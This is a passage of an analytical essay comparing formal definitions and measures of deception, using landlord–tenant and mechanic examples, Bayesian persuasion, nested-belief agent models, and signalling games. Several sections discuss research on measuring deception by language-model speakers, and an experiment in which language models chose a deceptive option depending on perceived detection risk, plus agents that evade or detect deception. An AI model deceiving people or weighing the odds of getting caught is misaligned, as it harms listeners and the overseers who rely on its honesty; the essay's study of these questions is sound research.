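Sobel considers a definition on which a message is deceptive if it leaves the listener's beliefs less accurate than the prior, and damaging if it leaves the listener worse off than they would have been taking the action that was best given the prior. He sees two shortcomings in this definition. A message can count as deceptive even though it doesn't influence beliefs, for instance because the listener ends up with the same belief whatever the speaker says. And in some situations the speaker can't avoid sending a deceptive message.

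The 2024 formula avoids part of the first objection because it compares two courses of action rather than a belief with the truth. If the listener's belief stays at the prior, the loss is 0, no matter how wrong the prior was.

The rest of the objection still holds. Suppose a tenant's prior probability that a house is sound is 0.6, but the tenant distrusts landlords so much that any contact with one, whatever the landlord says or leaves unsaid, lowers it to 0.3. The house is sound. The tenant walks away and loses 10 a month compared with acting on the prior, so under the 2024 formula the landlord is deceptive. Both of Sobel's objections apply, because the landlord's choice of words made no difference and no words would have helped. By his own test, none of the landlord's messages is deceptive, because none would have led to a better belief than the others.

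Abdulhai and colleagues could reply that they measure whether the listener would have been better off without the interaction, and this tenant would have been. That is a fair description of the encounter but a much less fair one of the landlord.

Sobel concedes that the second problem requires out-of-equilibrium behaviour, where someone's strategy or beliefs don't fit what the other is doing. The tenant above is an example. If a listener correctly understands the speaker's policy, its possible posteriors average out to its prior, so the speaker could always send some message that leaves the actual state at least as probable as before.

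But this assumes that the speaker can send the message. Suppose a landlord has a sound house but no certificate. The tenant sees no certificate, correctly lowers the probability of "sound" from 0.6 to 0.273, and misses out on 10 a month. Both have behaved reasonably and the landlord has concealed nothing, yet the landlord counts as deceptive when the prior is the baseline. When some messages are available only in some states, the second objection applies to the 2024 formula even in equilibrium.

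Averaging over the states the tenant thought possible could soften the verdict, but it would also clear every speaker whose listener has the right prior and the right model of the speaker, because free information never hurts such a listener on average. This would include a poker player who bluffs exactly as often as the opponent expects. In the tenant's case, landlords with a certificate cause no loss, because the tenant rents with or without it. Sound houses without a certificate have a probability of 0.15 and cost the tenant 10 a month, while faulty houses have a probability of 0.4 and save the tenant 10. The average loss is 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 a month, so landlords as a group would count as altruistic.

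*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) has a well-known example in which a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor designs an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. A "guilty" result raises the judge's probability of guilt to 0.5, which is just enough for a conviction, so she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows how the investigation was designed. Suppose she earns 1 for each correct verdict. On her prior alone, she would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. With the investigation she is still right 70% of the time, because she correctly acquits 40% of defendants and correctly convicts 30%. Her average loss compared with acting on her prior is therefore 0, although her loss when the defendant is innocent is 3/7. Compared with a fully informed judge,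 her average loss is 0.3.

For cases like this, Sobel suggests the word *persuasive* instead. A message is persuasive if it leads the listener to act differently than it would have on its prior beliefs alone. The "guilty" result is persuasive, and so is a truthful warning to a tenant who was about to rent a faulty house.

### The case for the prior

Despite these problems, the prior is easier to use in practice because the analyst doesn't need a list of everything the speaker could have said. Sobel's test does need one, since its result depends on the available alternatives. Under that test, the mechanic's hint counted as deceptive when he could name the part, but not when he had only the form. An analyst can go through every message in a model with 243 of them, but in an ordinary conversation the speaker could have said anything, and it is hard to know whether the list should include, for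 example, reading a full survey report aloud.

If the list of alternatives is long enough, it almost always contains something better than what the speaker said, so partial answers easily fail Sobel's test. In a disclosure game, where speakers can withhold information but can't make false claims, the test counts revealing only part of the truth as deceptive whenever full disclosure is feasible. Partial disclosure can still be the only equilibrium, for example when the listener isn't sure that the speaker knows the answer. Abdulhai and colleagues had reason to avoid such a standard, since they start from the observation that some omissions are inevitable.

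Ordinary speakers seem to treat partial truths more leniently than lies. In *Deceptive Communication*, Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021) found that people in a sender–receiver experiment preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when the evasion was a partial truth. This only weakly supports the prior, because people might think a partial truth is less deceptive, or they might just find it a more comfortable way to deceive.

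The effect of penalising the speaker is a more serious consideration. Sobel shows that a listener can be better off on average in an equilibrium with some damaging messages than in one where it ignores the speaker. By his definition, a speaker who is ignored is never deceptive, because no message changes anything. A penalty for incomplete answers helps the listener if it leads the speaker to disclose everything, but if it leads to empty talk, the listener loses whatever the incomplete answers were worth. Using the prior as the baseline carries less of this risk, because a hint that helps scores better than no hint.

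On the other hand, the analyst has to know what the prior was. Abdulhai and colleagues give an example of this going wrong in their 2025 paper. A seller answers questions about a house, and the authors judge every answer truthful. The number of the buyer's five beliefs that flip is 2, then 3, then 1, so the seller's "deceptive regret" is 2, on a scale that generally runs from 0 to 2.5, and the honest seller looks quite deceptive. The authors blame poorly chosen starting beliefs. That can't be the whole explanation, since if the seller's answers are true the buyer began with two features wrong and ended with none wrong, and a score that took account of direction would have cleared the seller even from that starting point. (The printed description of the house does give it the garage and basement that the seller denies. If the description is right, the seller lied twice, and the example doesn't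 show what the authors want it to.)

If the baseline is another message, the analyst still has to estimate what the listener would have believed after that message, which nobody sent. That belief usually depends on the prior as well.

### Comparing beliefs with one another

In slides from a later project, *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) starts from an ordering of beliefs instead of his earlier two definitions of a deceptive message. In this ordering, one belief can be "more deceptive" than another given the true state. He pairs each ordering with a family of listeners, so that one belief is more deceptive than another exactly when no listener in the family would do better with the first belief and at least one would do worse.

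| What the listener decides | Sobel's name for the ordering | When a belief is more deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to accept an offer | Binary-action | It puts more probability on the states in which the wrong answer would be right |
| Which option is the right one | Proportional (the "deceptive" of 2019) | It gives the true state worse odds against at least one rival and better odds against none |
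| How much to buy | Monotone | For example, the true state is the lowest one and the belief shifts probability upwards |
| Anything at all | Strong | The other belief lies on the straight line between it and certainty of the truth |

The larger the family of listeners, the fewer pairs of beliefs the ordering can rank. Sobel describes strong deception as the conservative choice. The other choices require the analyst to know what kind of decision the listener faces, but not the exact payoffs.

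The binary-action ordering deals with a weakness of measuring one particular listener's loss. The lie that raised a tenant's probability from 0.6 to 0.931 cost that tenant nothing, because the tenant would have rented anyway. But a tenant who stood to lose 20 a month from a faulty house, instead of 10, would rent only above 2/3, so the lie would have changed that tenant's decision. Because renting is a decision to accept or reject, the ordering counts 0.931 as more deceptive than 0.6, whoever heard the lie.

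The new approach also separates the question of which of two beliefs is worse from the question of which belief to use for comparison. The two are often confused in the dispute over the prior. Sobel still calls a message deceptive if another available message would have led to a less deceptive belief, but his orderings would work equally well for comparing the listener's belief with its prior. One of his variations ranks beliefs only by the probability they give to the true state. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* ranks them the same way, but it compares the listener's belief with the prior and also requires that the sender benefit. The mechanic's hint raises the probability of part 1 from 1/3 to 1/2, so it isn't deceptive by the essay's definition, whatever the mechanic gains from it. Sobel's definition counts the hint as deceptive because the truth would have raised the probability to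 1.

Sobel applies the approach to cases involving the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which treats a practice as deceptive if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and has a material effect on that consumer. In his terms, this standard is closer to damage than to deception. For each case he names the alternative message. Volkswagen advertised diesel cars as harmless to the environment while hiding devices that cheated emissions tests, and the alternative is either telling the truth or saying nothing. Kellogg's claimed that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The FTC argued that this was misleading though not literally false, since half of the children in the study showed no improvement. Here the alternative is either a full account of the evidence or a remark about some other quality of the cereal.

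The choice of baseline matters more for the cereal than for the cars. A buyer who wanted a clean car would have done better if told the truth or told nothing. A parent might still have bought the cereal after reading the full study, or after reading only that it tasted good.

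## What each side believes about the other

The landlord's lie worked because of what the naive tenant assumed about landlords. A tenant with different assumptions might not have rented, so the harm a policy can do depends on the listener as well as the speaker.

### One landlord and three tenants

Suppose a landlord calls every sound house sound, but also calls some of the faulty ones sound and admits the fault in the rest. The share of faulty houses the landlord calls sound is the *lying rate*, q. Each let lasts one month, and the tenant's prior, that 40% of the houses are sound, is correct.

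An *informed tenant* knows q. If q is 1/2, Bayes' rule gives

P(sound | "it is sound") = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 0.571

and the tenant rents. Averaged over all the houses, this earns 0.4 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 1 a month, compared with 0 for staying away. That average includes the 30% of houses about which the landlord lies, each of which costs the tenant 10.

At any other lying rate, a tenant who rents whenever the landlord says "sound" earns on average

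0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × q × 10 = 4 − 6q

This is positive until q reaches 2/3. Above that rate, the informed tenant's posterior falls below 0.5, and she stops renting. A naive tenant's posterior stays at 0.857, so he keeps renting. If the landlord calls every house sound, the naive tenant loses 2 a month on average.

A *suspicious tenant* tries to work out what the landlord is thinking. A landlord who expects a naive tenant does best by calling every house sound, because the naive tenant will then always rent. The suspicious tenant therefore learns nothing from the statement, keeps the probability at 0.4 and does not rent.

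| Lying rate | Correct probability of "sound" after the statement | Naive tenant's average | Informed tenant's average | Suspicious tenant's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.571 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The naive tenant does as well as the informed one at every lying rate up to 2/3, because both rent whenever the landlord says "sound". Suspicion protects the tenant from the worst landlord but leaves them 4 a month worse off with an honest one. The listener's loss, measured against the prior, doesn't include that 4 a month.

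The suspicious tenant also has a problem if an honest landlord says "it is faulty". According to the tenant's model, no landlord ever says this, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The tenant can tell that the model is wrong but not what to believe instead.

### Why an informed listener cannot lose on average

The informed tenant's column never drops below 0, and the same holds for any listener that has a correct prior and a correct model of the speaker and responds optimally. Let b₀(s) be the prior probability of state s, P(m | s) the probability that the speaker sends message m in that state, and r(s, a) the listener's reward for action a. The listener picks the best action after each message, so its average reward is

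Σₘ maxₐ Σₛ b₀(s) P(m | s) r(s, a)

Let a₀ be the action that is best on the prior alone. The best action after a message earns at least as much as a₀ would, so this average is at least

Σₘ Σₛ b₀(s) P(m | s) r(s, a₀) = Σₛ b₀(s) r(s, a₀)

The two sides are equal because the message probabilities in each state add up to 1. The right-hand side is the listener's payoff from ignoring the speaker. The listener can always ignore the message and choose a₀, so it chooses another action only when that gives it a higher payoff.

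The guarantee applies to the average over states, whereas the formula of Abdulhai and colleagues holds the state fixed. With a lying rate of 1/2, the listener's average loss is 5 when the house is faulty and −10 when it is sound. Under the formula, the same landlord with the same policy is therefore deceptive about a faulty house and altruistic about a sound one. Weighted by the prior, the average loss is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, so the informed tenant gains 1 on average.

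The tenant can lose on average if any one of the three conditions fails. Suppose only 20% of the houses are sound but the tenant still believes that 40% are. Knowing that the lying rate is 1/2, the tenant puts the probability that the house is sound at 0.571 and rents, and the average payoff is now 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = −2. The naive tenant loses because of a wrong model of the speaker. A tenant who correctly concludes that the landlord's word is worthless but rents anyway fails to respond optimally, and loses as much as the naive one.

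### Truth, hiding and misinformation

The landlord can still choose the lying rate that pays best against an informed tenant. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, study this kind of choice. Their speaker announces a policy in advance and can't depart from it, like the prosecutor in *Bayesian Persuasion*. They distinguish three ways of giving information:

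- *Full revelation*: every state has its own message.
- *Truthful hiding*: each state always leads to the same message, but several states share one. A mechanic who says only "engine" or "brakes", whichever part has failed, is hiding information in this way. If all states share one message, the speaker reveals nothing.
- *Misinformation*: the speaker randomises, so that a state sometimes leads to one message and sometimes to another, and at least one of these messages can also come from a different state.

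Most of their results concern a listener that earns 1 for identifying the state and 0 otherwise. The tenant's decision has the same structure, because the right action is worth 10 more than the wrong one whether the house is sound or faulty. With two states, the landlord's interests determine the answer.

| What the landlord wants | Best policy for the landlord | What the tenant does |
|---|---|---|
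| To let a sound house but not a faulty one, perhaps because tenants sue | Full revelation | Rents only the sound houses |
| An empty house in either state, perhaps in order to sell it | No information | Stays away, as on the prior |
| To let the house in either state | Misinformation, with a lying rate of 2/3 | Rents 80% of the houses |

In the last case, the landlord lies just often enough to leave the tenant indifferent at 0.5. By assumption, an indifferent listener does what the speaker prefers. An honest landlord would rent out only 40% of the houses. The tenant's average reward is 0, so the landlord gets the whole benefit of the information, even though the tenant knew the policy all along.

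The speaker does best to reveal everything when both sides have the same rewards, and nothing when one side's gain is always the other's loss, because anything that helps the listener choose then hurts the speaker. Kazıklı and colleagues prove that, for a listener trying to identify the state, the speaker needs no other policy if its expected payoff changes continuously with the listener's belief. Misinformation and partial hiding can therefore help only if the payoff jumps at some belief. The landlord's payoff jumps when the tenant's belief reaches 0.5, because the tenant then switches from staying away to renting. The landlord profits by raising the tenant's belief to 0.5 for as many faulty houses as possible.

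This also makes the best policy easier to find, because the speaker needs to consider only beliefs in which the listener is certain of one state or exactly undecided between several. With three states, there are seven such beliefs.

"Misinformation" is a slightly odd name for this policy, because it gives nobody a wrong probability. When this landlord calls a house "sound", the tenant believes there is a 0.5 probability that it is, and exactly half of the houses the landlord describes this way are sound. Yet the landlord lies about two out of three faulty houses. Whether that is deception depends on whether one considers the statement, the individual tenant or the average across tenants.

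The result depends heavily on the assumption that the speaker can't depart from the announced policy. A landlord with a faulty house would rather call it sound every time. A tenant who can't check the lying rate should expect this and return to a belief of 0.4, and then the landlord lets no houses. Something has to hold the landlord to the lying rate of 2/3, such as an inspection procedure that outsiders can audit, or a reputation built up over several rounds.

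### Models of models

Most listeners have to infer the speaker's policy because nobody tells them what it is. They can do this with Gmytrasiewicz's *communicative interactive POMDP*, a framework of nested models.

Each agent has beliefs about an *interactive state*, which combines the state of the world with a model of the other agent. That model includes what the other agent believes, wants, can do, and can observe. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the world. An agent at level 1 also has beliefs about the other agent, which it takes to be at level 0, and so on. An agent may consider several lower levels for the other agent at once, but never its own level or above, so it can work out what the other will do in a finite number of steps.

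In this framework, a message is a probability distribution over some of the facts, such as "I think it is 60% likely that the house is sound". The speaker may send any such message, whatever it believes, so the listener has to judge whether the message is sincere.

The naive listener treats sincerity as a fixed number. Gmytrasiewicz's listener derives it from the speaker's interests, using

P(message) ∝ exp(λ × the speaker's expected utility from sending it)

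where λ measures how rational the speaker is. At λ = 0 the speaker picks messages at random, and as λ grows it becomes ever more likely to pick the best one.

Suppose letting the house is worth 2 to the landlord and leaving it empty is worth 0, that λ = 1, and that the landlord expects the tenant to believe whatever the landlord says. Calling the house sound is then worth 2 and calling it faulty is worth 0. The landlord says "sound" with probability e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.881 whether or not it is, so the tenant learns nothing and the tenant's belief stays at 0.4. The tenant would learn nothing at any other value of λ either, because the landlord's payoffs are the same in both states.

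Now add a fine of 3 for letting a faulty house as sound. The lie is worth 2 − 3 = −1, so its probability falls to e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 1) ≈ 0.269, and

P(sound | "it is sound") = (0.4 × 0.881) / (0.4 × 0.881 + 0.6 × 0.269) ≈ 0.686

The tenant now rents. The fine has made the landlord's statement informative, and the tenant needed no opinion about the landlord's character.

Gmytrasiewicz illustrates belief updating with a game in which two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. An agent that listens hears a growl from the correct side 60% of the time. One growl from the left raises its probability that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.6, and a second raises it to 0.69. If a sincere partner then reports a probability of 0.6, a literal listener that put all its weight on the message would drop from 0.69 to 0.6. A listener that models its partner infers that the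 partner also heard a growl from the left, treats this as a third growl and rises to 0.77. If both agents keep hearing growls from the left and exchanging such reports, the listener reaches 0.94 at the fifth time step instead of the eighth.

The agents in this game share the same rewards, so neither has a reason to lie. A listener that isn't sure of this has to consider that its partner might lie, and can treat the partner's messages as evidence about its loyalty. That evidence can be very weak. Suppose the partner is equally likely to be a friend who reports the side of the growl truthfully or an enemy who always reports the opposite side. If the listener has heard one growl from the left and the partner also says "left", the listener learns nothing about the tiger from the message, and the probability that the partner is a friend rises only from 0.5 to 0.52. Gmytrasiewicz leaves a full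 treatment of deception to later work, but suggests that agents can protect themselves by reasoning to a greater depth or planning further ahead than the speaker.

The computation needed to model nested beliefs grows exponentially with the number of levels. If an agent considers up to M models of the other at each of l levels, it has to solve Mˡ separate decision problems. Ten models at three levels give 1,000 problems. A naive listener takes much less computation, which is a good reason to use one in a simulation, but this does not suggest that people are naive.

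### Noticing that no model fits

A speaker may reason one level deeper than an agent, however deep the agent's reasoning goes. Alon and colleagues designed the *ℵ-IPOMDP* (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) for the shallower agent. It extends an interactive POMDP with a test of whether the speaker's behaviour fits any of the agent's models, and a policy to follow when it fits none.

In this model, levels of mentalising, meaning reasoning about other minds, start at −1. An agent at level −1 reacts to events without modelling anyone, an agent at level 0 assumes others are at level −1, and an agent at level 1 assumes they are at level 0. A speaker *installs a false belief* if, for some stretch of the game, the listener thinks another type of speaker is at least as likely as the true one. The false belief is about the speaker's type, and the signals are moves in a game, not statements.

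The main experiment is a simulated ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender divides one unit of money and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. The receiver is at level 0 and knows of two kinds of sender. Some make random offers. Others start low and offer more after a rejection, as long as they can keep a minimum share for themselves. The receiver's best response is to reject low offers from a sender who will raise them and to accept any offer from a random sender, since rejection doesn't affect a random sender's next offer.

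A sender at level 1 takes advantage of this by opening with a fairly generous offer. The receiver infers that the sender must be random, because the other kind of sender would be unlikely to begin that way. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. On average, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's minimum.

The receiver can't use Bayes' rule to discover that the true hypothesis is missing from its list, because the rule only compares the listed hypotheses with each other. A random sender is just as likely to produce ten low offers in a row as any other particular sequence of ten, so the low offers don't count against the hypothesis that the sender is random. To notice the omission, the receiver must separately check whether the best hypothesis on the list fits the offers at all.

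Alon and colleagues use two such checks. One compares the sender's offers with typical sequences that the receiver simulates for each type of sender it knows. In the ultimatum game, this check compresses the sequences with the file-compression program gzip, because a long run of identical offers compresses much better than a random sequence. The other check compares the receiver's total reward with the range it would expect from each type. If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game.

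The same idea works in the rental example. A naive tenant with a prior of 0.4 expects to be told "it is sound" for 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of houses. If a landlord says it about ten houses in a row, the probability under the tenant's model is 0.42¹⁰, or about 1 in 6,000. The tenant can become suspicious without seeing any of the houses. But the landlord might be honest and have ten well-kept houses, in which case the tenant's prior was wrong. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that their test can misclassify this sort of error as deception, and that an oversensitive agent would behave as if paranoid.

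When no type is left, the receiver stops using its beliefs about the sender and rejects every further offer. This hurts both players, and the sender can predict it, so the sender has a reason to avoid it. With the mechanism in place, a level-1 sender still pretends to be random but has to vary its offers and be more generous to pass the checks. At one setting, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

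That figure measures fairness, and a fairer split can leave the receiver with less money. Against a sender with a low minimum, some settings reduced the receiver's reward by more than half compared with being deceived without the mechanism. Against a sender that really was random, strict settings caused false alarms, and the receiver turned down money it could have had. A sender with a high minimum often preferred not to engage. No single setting was best against all three senders.

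The other experiment is a zero-sum game in which the row player may know which of two payoff tables applies, and the column player must infer it from the row player's moves. If an informed row player moves straightforwardly, a level-0 column player works out the table and both get 0. A level-1 row player opens with a move typical of the wrong table, and the level-0 column player responds by choosing a column that loses it 4 a round. A level-2 column player recognises the deception and gains 2 a round. The regret between levels, which is the difference between the victim's payoff and that of an agent two levels above it, is therefore 6 a round.

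The level-1 row player is now the victim, since it can't make sense of a level-2 opponent. With the mechanism, it notices that the column player is behaving oddly and switches to the move with the best worst case, which here means playing honestly. Both players' payoffs then return to 0. The mechanism works better in this game because the fallback is safe. An informed tenant can also safely ignore the landlord, whereas a receiver that rejects every offer gives up all its remaining income.

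### A speaker who misjudges the risk

A threat deters only a speaker who takes it seriously. Alon and colleagues assume that a deceptive speaker can predict the listener's response, but speakers can also be wrong about listeners. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines a speaker who is wrong about the risk of detection.

Their agent chooses between honesty, which earns 10, and deception, which earns 100 if it succeeds and −100 if the agent is caught. Deception pays only if the probability of detection is below

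(100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45

Suppose the true probability is 0.6. Deception then earns 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20 on average, so an agent that knew this probability would be honest. Xu and colleagues assume that the agent can consider only a limited range of probabilities, and they ask which behaviour can persist as it learns from experience.

- If the whole range lies below 0.45, the agent always deceives. An agent that can't imagine a risk above 0.1 will settle on 0.1 however often it is caught, because that is the closest it can get to the truth. It still expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 from deception.
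- If the range includes values on both sides of 0.45, honesty can last, but only because an honest agent never tests the risk. Nothing it observes rules out a more optimistic belief, so it may try deception, get caught and return to honesty.
- If the whole range lies above 0.45, the agent is always honest, and would remain so even if nobody were checking.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the agent's range of beliefs matters, not the size of the penalty. This is too strong, since the penalty helps determine the threshold. If the penalty were more than 800 instead of 100, even an agent that put the risk at 0.1 would expect less than 10 from deception, and it would stop once experience had brought its estimate to 0.1. Their argument holds much better for the frequency of checks, since catching this agent 90% of the time instead of 60% would not change its beliefs.

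To test the theory, six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, played 50 rounds at each of 11 detection probabilities from 0 to 1. System prompts gave the models a range of beliefs, and the models could see the results of the last ten rounds. Models with an overconfident prompt chose deception nearly every time, even when detection was almost certain, while those with a pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. Models given a range of 0.1 to 0.6 chose deception less often as the risk rose, but often still chose it when the risk was above 0.45.

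The overconfident and pessimistic results may show little more than that the models followed their prompts. The theory requires other beliefs to be impossible, but a prompt only encourages a belief. The experiment also had no listener. "Deception" was the name of a risky option with a payoff, so the results bear on when a speaker will take that risk, not on how deception would change a listener's beliefs or rewards.

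## Scoring beliefs instead of outcomes

A tenant with a prior of 0.6 that the house is sound rents the faulty house whether or not the landlord lies, so the lie doesn't reduce the tenant's task reward. But it does make the tenant much more confident of something false. An analyst can make the score reflect this by changing the reward and keeping the formula for the listener's loss. Abdulhai and colleagues designed the 2024 definition to allow this.

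### Rewarding the listener for being right

The simplest *belief reward* is the probability that the listener gives to the actual state. The tenant starts with 0.4 for "faulty", and the lie lowers this to 0.069. For one month,

belief loss = 0.4 − 0.069 ≈ 0.33

while the task loss is 0. The table shows the same lie about the same faulty house for four different tenants.

| Prior for "sound" | Probability of the truth before the lie | Probability of the truth after it | Belief loss | Task loss per month |
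|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.679 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.143 | 0.46 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.069 | 0.33 | 0 |

Under belief reward, the landlord is deceptive in every row. This verdict does not depend on the tenant's actions or their payoffs, so adding a survey to the options, which changed the task verdict for several tenants, makes no difference here. However, a belief loss of 0.33 does not measure harm, since a false belief about the doorbell can score as high as one about the foundations.

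The formula scores actions, so the analyst has to treat the listener's stated belief as its action, and a listener whose score is the probability it states for the truth should exaggerate. A tenant who believes the house is sound with probability 0.6 gets an average score of 0.6 by stating that it is certainly sound, but only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 by stating 0.6. The analyst can avoid this by reading the belief directly, or by using a score under which honesty is the listener's best strategy, such as the logarithm of the probability given to the truth or the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors over all the states. All three scores agree on whether a message made a belief better or worse when there are only two states, but they can disagree when there are more.

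### Two formulas for a dialogue

In their 2025 paper, Abdulhai and colleagues apply belief measures to whole conversations. They describe the listener's belief by one number for each of k features instead of one for each possible state. Let φ be the list of true values (1 for a feature the house has, 0 for one it lacks), bₜ the listener's beliefs after the speaker's t-th utterance, and n the number of utterances. The sign ‖ ‖₁ means "add up the absolute differences". Then

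deceptive regret = (1/n) Σₜ₌₁ⁿ ‖bₜ − bₜ₋₁‖₁

belief misalignment = (1/n) (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁)

The first measures how far each utterance moves the listener's beliefs, in any direction. The second compares how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth at the end with how far they were at the start.

"Regret" therefore means a difference in reward in the 2024 paper and the size of a change in belief in the 2025 paper.

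A true message shows how the two formulas differ. Suppose the tenant's prior for "sound" is 0.4, the house is faulty, and the landlord says it is. The tenant's probability for "sound" falls from 0.4 to 0.069. Deceptive regret is 0.33, but belief misalignment is −0.33 because the tenant is now closer to the truth.

Each true value lies at one end of its scale, so any change in a belief moves either away from the truth or towards it. The two formulas therefore use the same ingredients:

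deceptive regret = (movement away + movement towards) / n

belief misalignment = (movement away − movement towards) / n

For one message about one feature, belief misalignment equals the belief loss from the table. It follows the 2024 definition more closely than the measure that kept the name does, though it depends only on the first and last beliefs, because the steps in between cancel.

The house seller whose truthful answers earned a deceptive regret of 2 does much better on the new measure. The buyer's wrong beliefs fell from two to none, so belief misalignment is (0 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.67. (The printed dialogue has only two replies from the seller. Dividing by two would give −1, and the same verdict.)

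In practice the measure is coarser than its formula. Under the prompt, a language model must give its best guess about each belief as a single whole number, and the beliefs in the paper's worked examples are all 0 or 1. A tenant whose belief moves from 0.6 to 0.931 would count as believing "sound" both times, so belief misalignment would be 0 for the same lie that task reward missed.

### Where each measure goes wrong

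Abdulhai and colleagues compare these two measures with three others in which a language model is given the facts and judges each utterance. They list a weakness for each of the five.

| Measure | What it records | Weakness the authors list |
|---|---|---|
| Deception count | The share of utterances the judge calls deceptive | Misses the omission of critical information |
| Deception rating | The judge's average rating, from 1 to 5 | Can be too low when a false or misleading claim is hedged |
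| Falsehood count | The share of utterances the judge calls false | Misses plausible but misleading framing |
| Deceptive regret | The average size of the change in belief | Can be high for an honest speaker if the listener started out badly wrong |
| Belief misalignment | The average change in distance from the truth | Too high if the listener misreads the speaker or overreacts to small cues, too low if the listener resists updating |

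They say that the last weakness doesn't affect their own results because their listener is rational, but two of their worked examples cast doubt on this.

In the first dialogue, a charity worker talks about a planned community kitchen and avoids mentioning that the charity lacks the team a donor might expect and has not yet helped 100 children. The deception count is 0 and belief misalignment is 0.25, which the paper attributes to the omissions. But according to the beliefs printed with the dialogue, the donor already believed that the charity had the team and had helped 100 children before the worker spoke, and still believed both at the end, so neither belief can contribute to a before-and-after difference. The whole 0.25 comes from the final reading of the donor's beliefs, where the donor wrongly concludes that the charity has high administrative costs and stops believing in the kitchen,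 both of which make the charity look worse.

In the second, a nutritionist is evasive about whether cutting out carbohydrates boosts energy, which it does in this scenario. Belief misalignment is 0.33, while the falsehood count is 0. The authors say that the evasive reply misled the patient about carbohydrates. But the patient's estimated belief about carbohydrates changes three turns before that, after the nutritionist's first reply, which was about protein. After the first reply, the estimated beliefs match the patient's stated preferences on every item. The model estimating the beliefs may have mistaken what the patient wanted to do for what the patient thought would work.

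In both examples the score supports the intended verdict, but not for the reason given. Such errors might average out over thousands of dialogues, and the measure's agreement with human ratings is separate evidence in its favour. But better estimates wouldn't solve another problem in the charity example. An omission that leaves a false belief in place doesn't change that belief, so no comparison with the prior can detect it.

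### Misinformation in signalling games

Philosophers of biology reached the same problem through the *sender–receiver games* that David Lewis introduced in 1969. Godfrey-Smith's *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* (2012) describes the simplest case, in which one agent sees the world but can only make signs, and a second agent sees only the signs but can act. The signs have no meaning at the start, and what the listener can learn from a sign depends on when the speaker tends to send it.

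In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms wanted an account that covered bacteria and fireflies as well as people, so he defined information by how a signal changes the probabilities of states, without mentioning minds. He calls a signal *misinformation* if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises that of any other state, a definition that Fallis and Lewis quote in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*. To count as deceptive, a signal must also meet other conditions, including benefiting the sender.

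The second half of that definition is too broad. When the mechanic truthfully says "it isn't part 3", the probabilities go from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). The fault is in part 1, but the probability of part 2 has risen, so the hint is misinformation by this definition. Fallis and Lewis object using the example of a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. Someone who lifts the third cup and finds nothing changes their probabilities in the same way, and has plainly learned something. Ruling out a false possibility always raises the probabilities of those that remain, including the other false ones.

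They also show that the definition gives odd results when evidence accumulates. Suppose the first of three states is the actual one.

| Probabilities before | Probabilities after | False state that gains | Verdict on Skyrms's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | The second | Misleading |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | The third | Misleading |
| (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | The third | Misleading |
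| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | None | Not misleading |

The first and third changes together produce the last one, so two misleading steps add up to a change that misleads nobody.

Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal is misleading if and only if it makes the listener's probabilities less accurate overall. They don't choose between the logarithm, the Brier score and other measures of accuracy, because the measures agree on all these cases. Skyrms's book disputes Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible, using a game in which every signal is deceptive by Skyrms's definition. Fallis and Lewis reply that none of these signals is misleading by their definition, because each only rules out a false state. Martínez argues in *Deception as cooperation* that Skyrms's account labels some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

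The accuracy test has its own awkward consequence, which is that mimicry can stop counting as deceptive once the prey have adapted to it. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* simplifies this with numbers. Before any signal, a male thinks that a patch of forest contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. If mates and predators both flash, and the males' responses have adapted to this, a flash rules out "nothing" and raises the probability of a predator to 1/3. A male who responds to a predator is therefore eaten even though the flash made his beliefs more accurate. Fallis and Lewis accept that the signal is sneaky but not deceptive. They say it was deceptive only when the mimicry was new and the flash still made a predator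 seem less likely.

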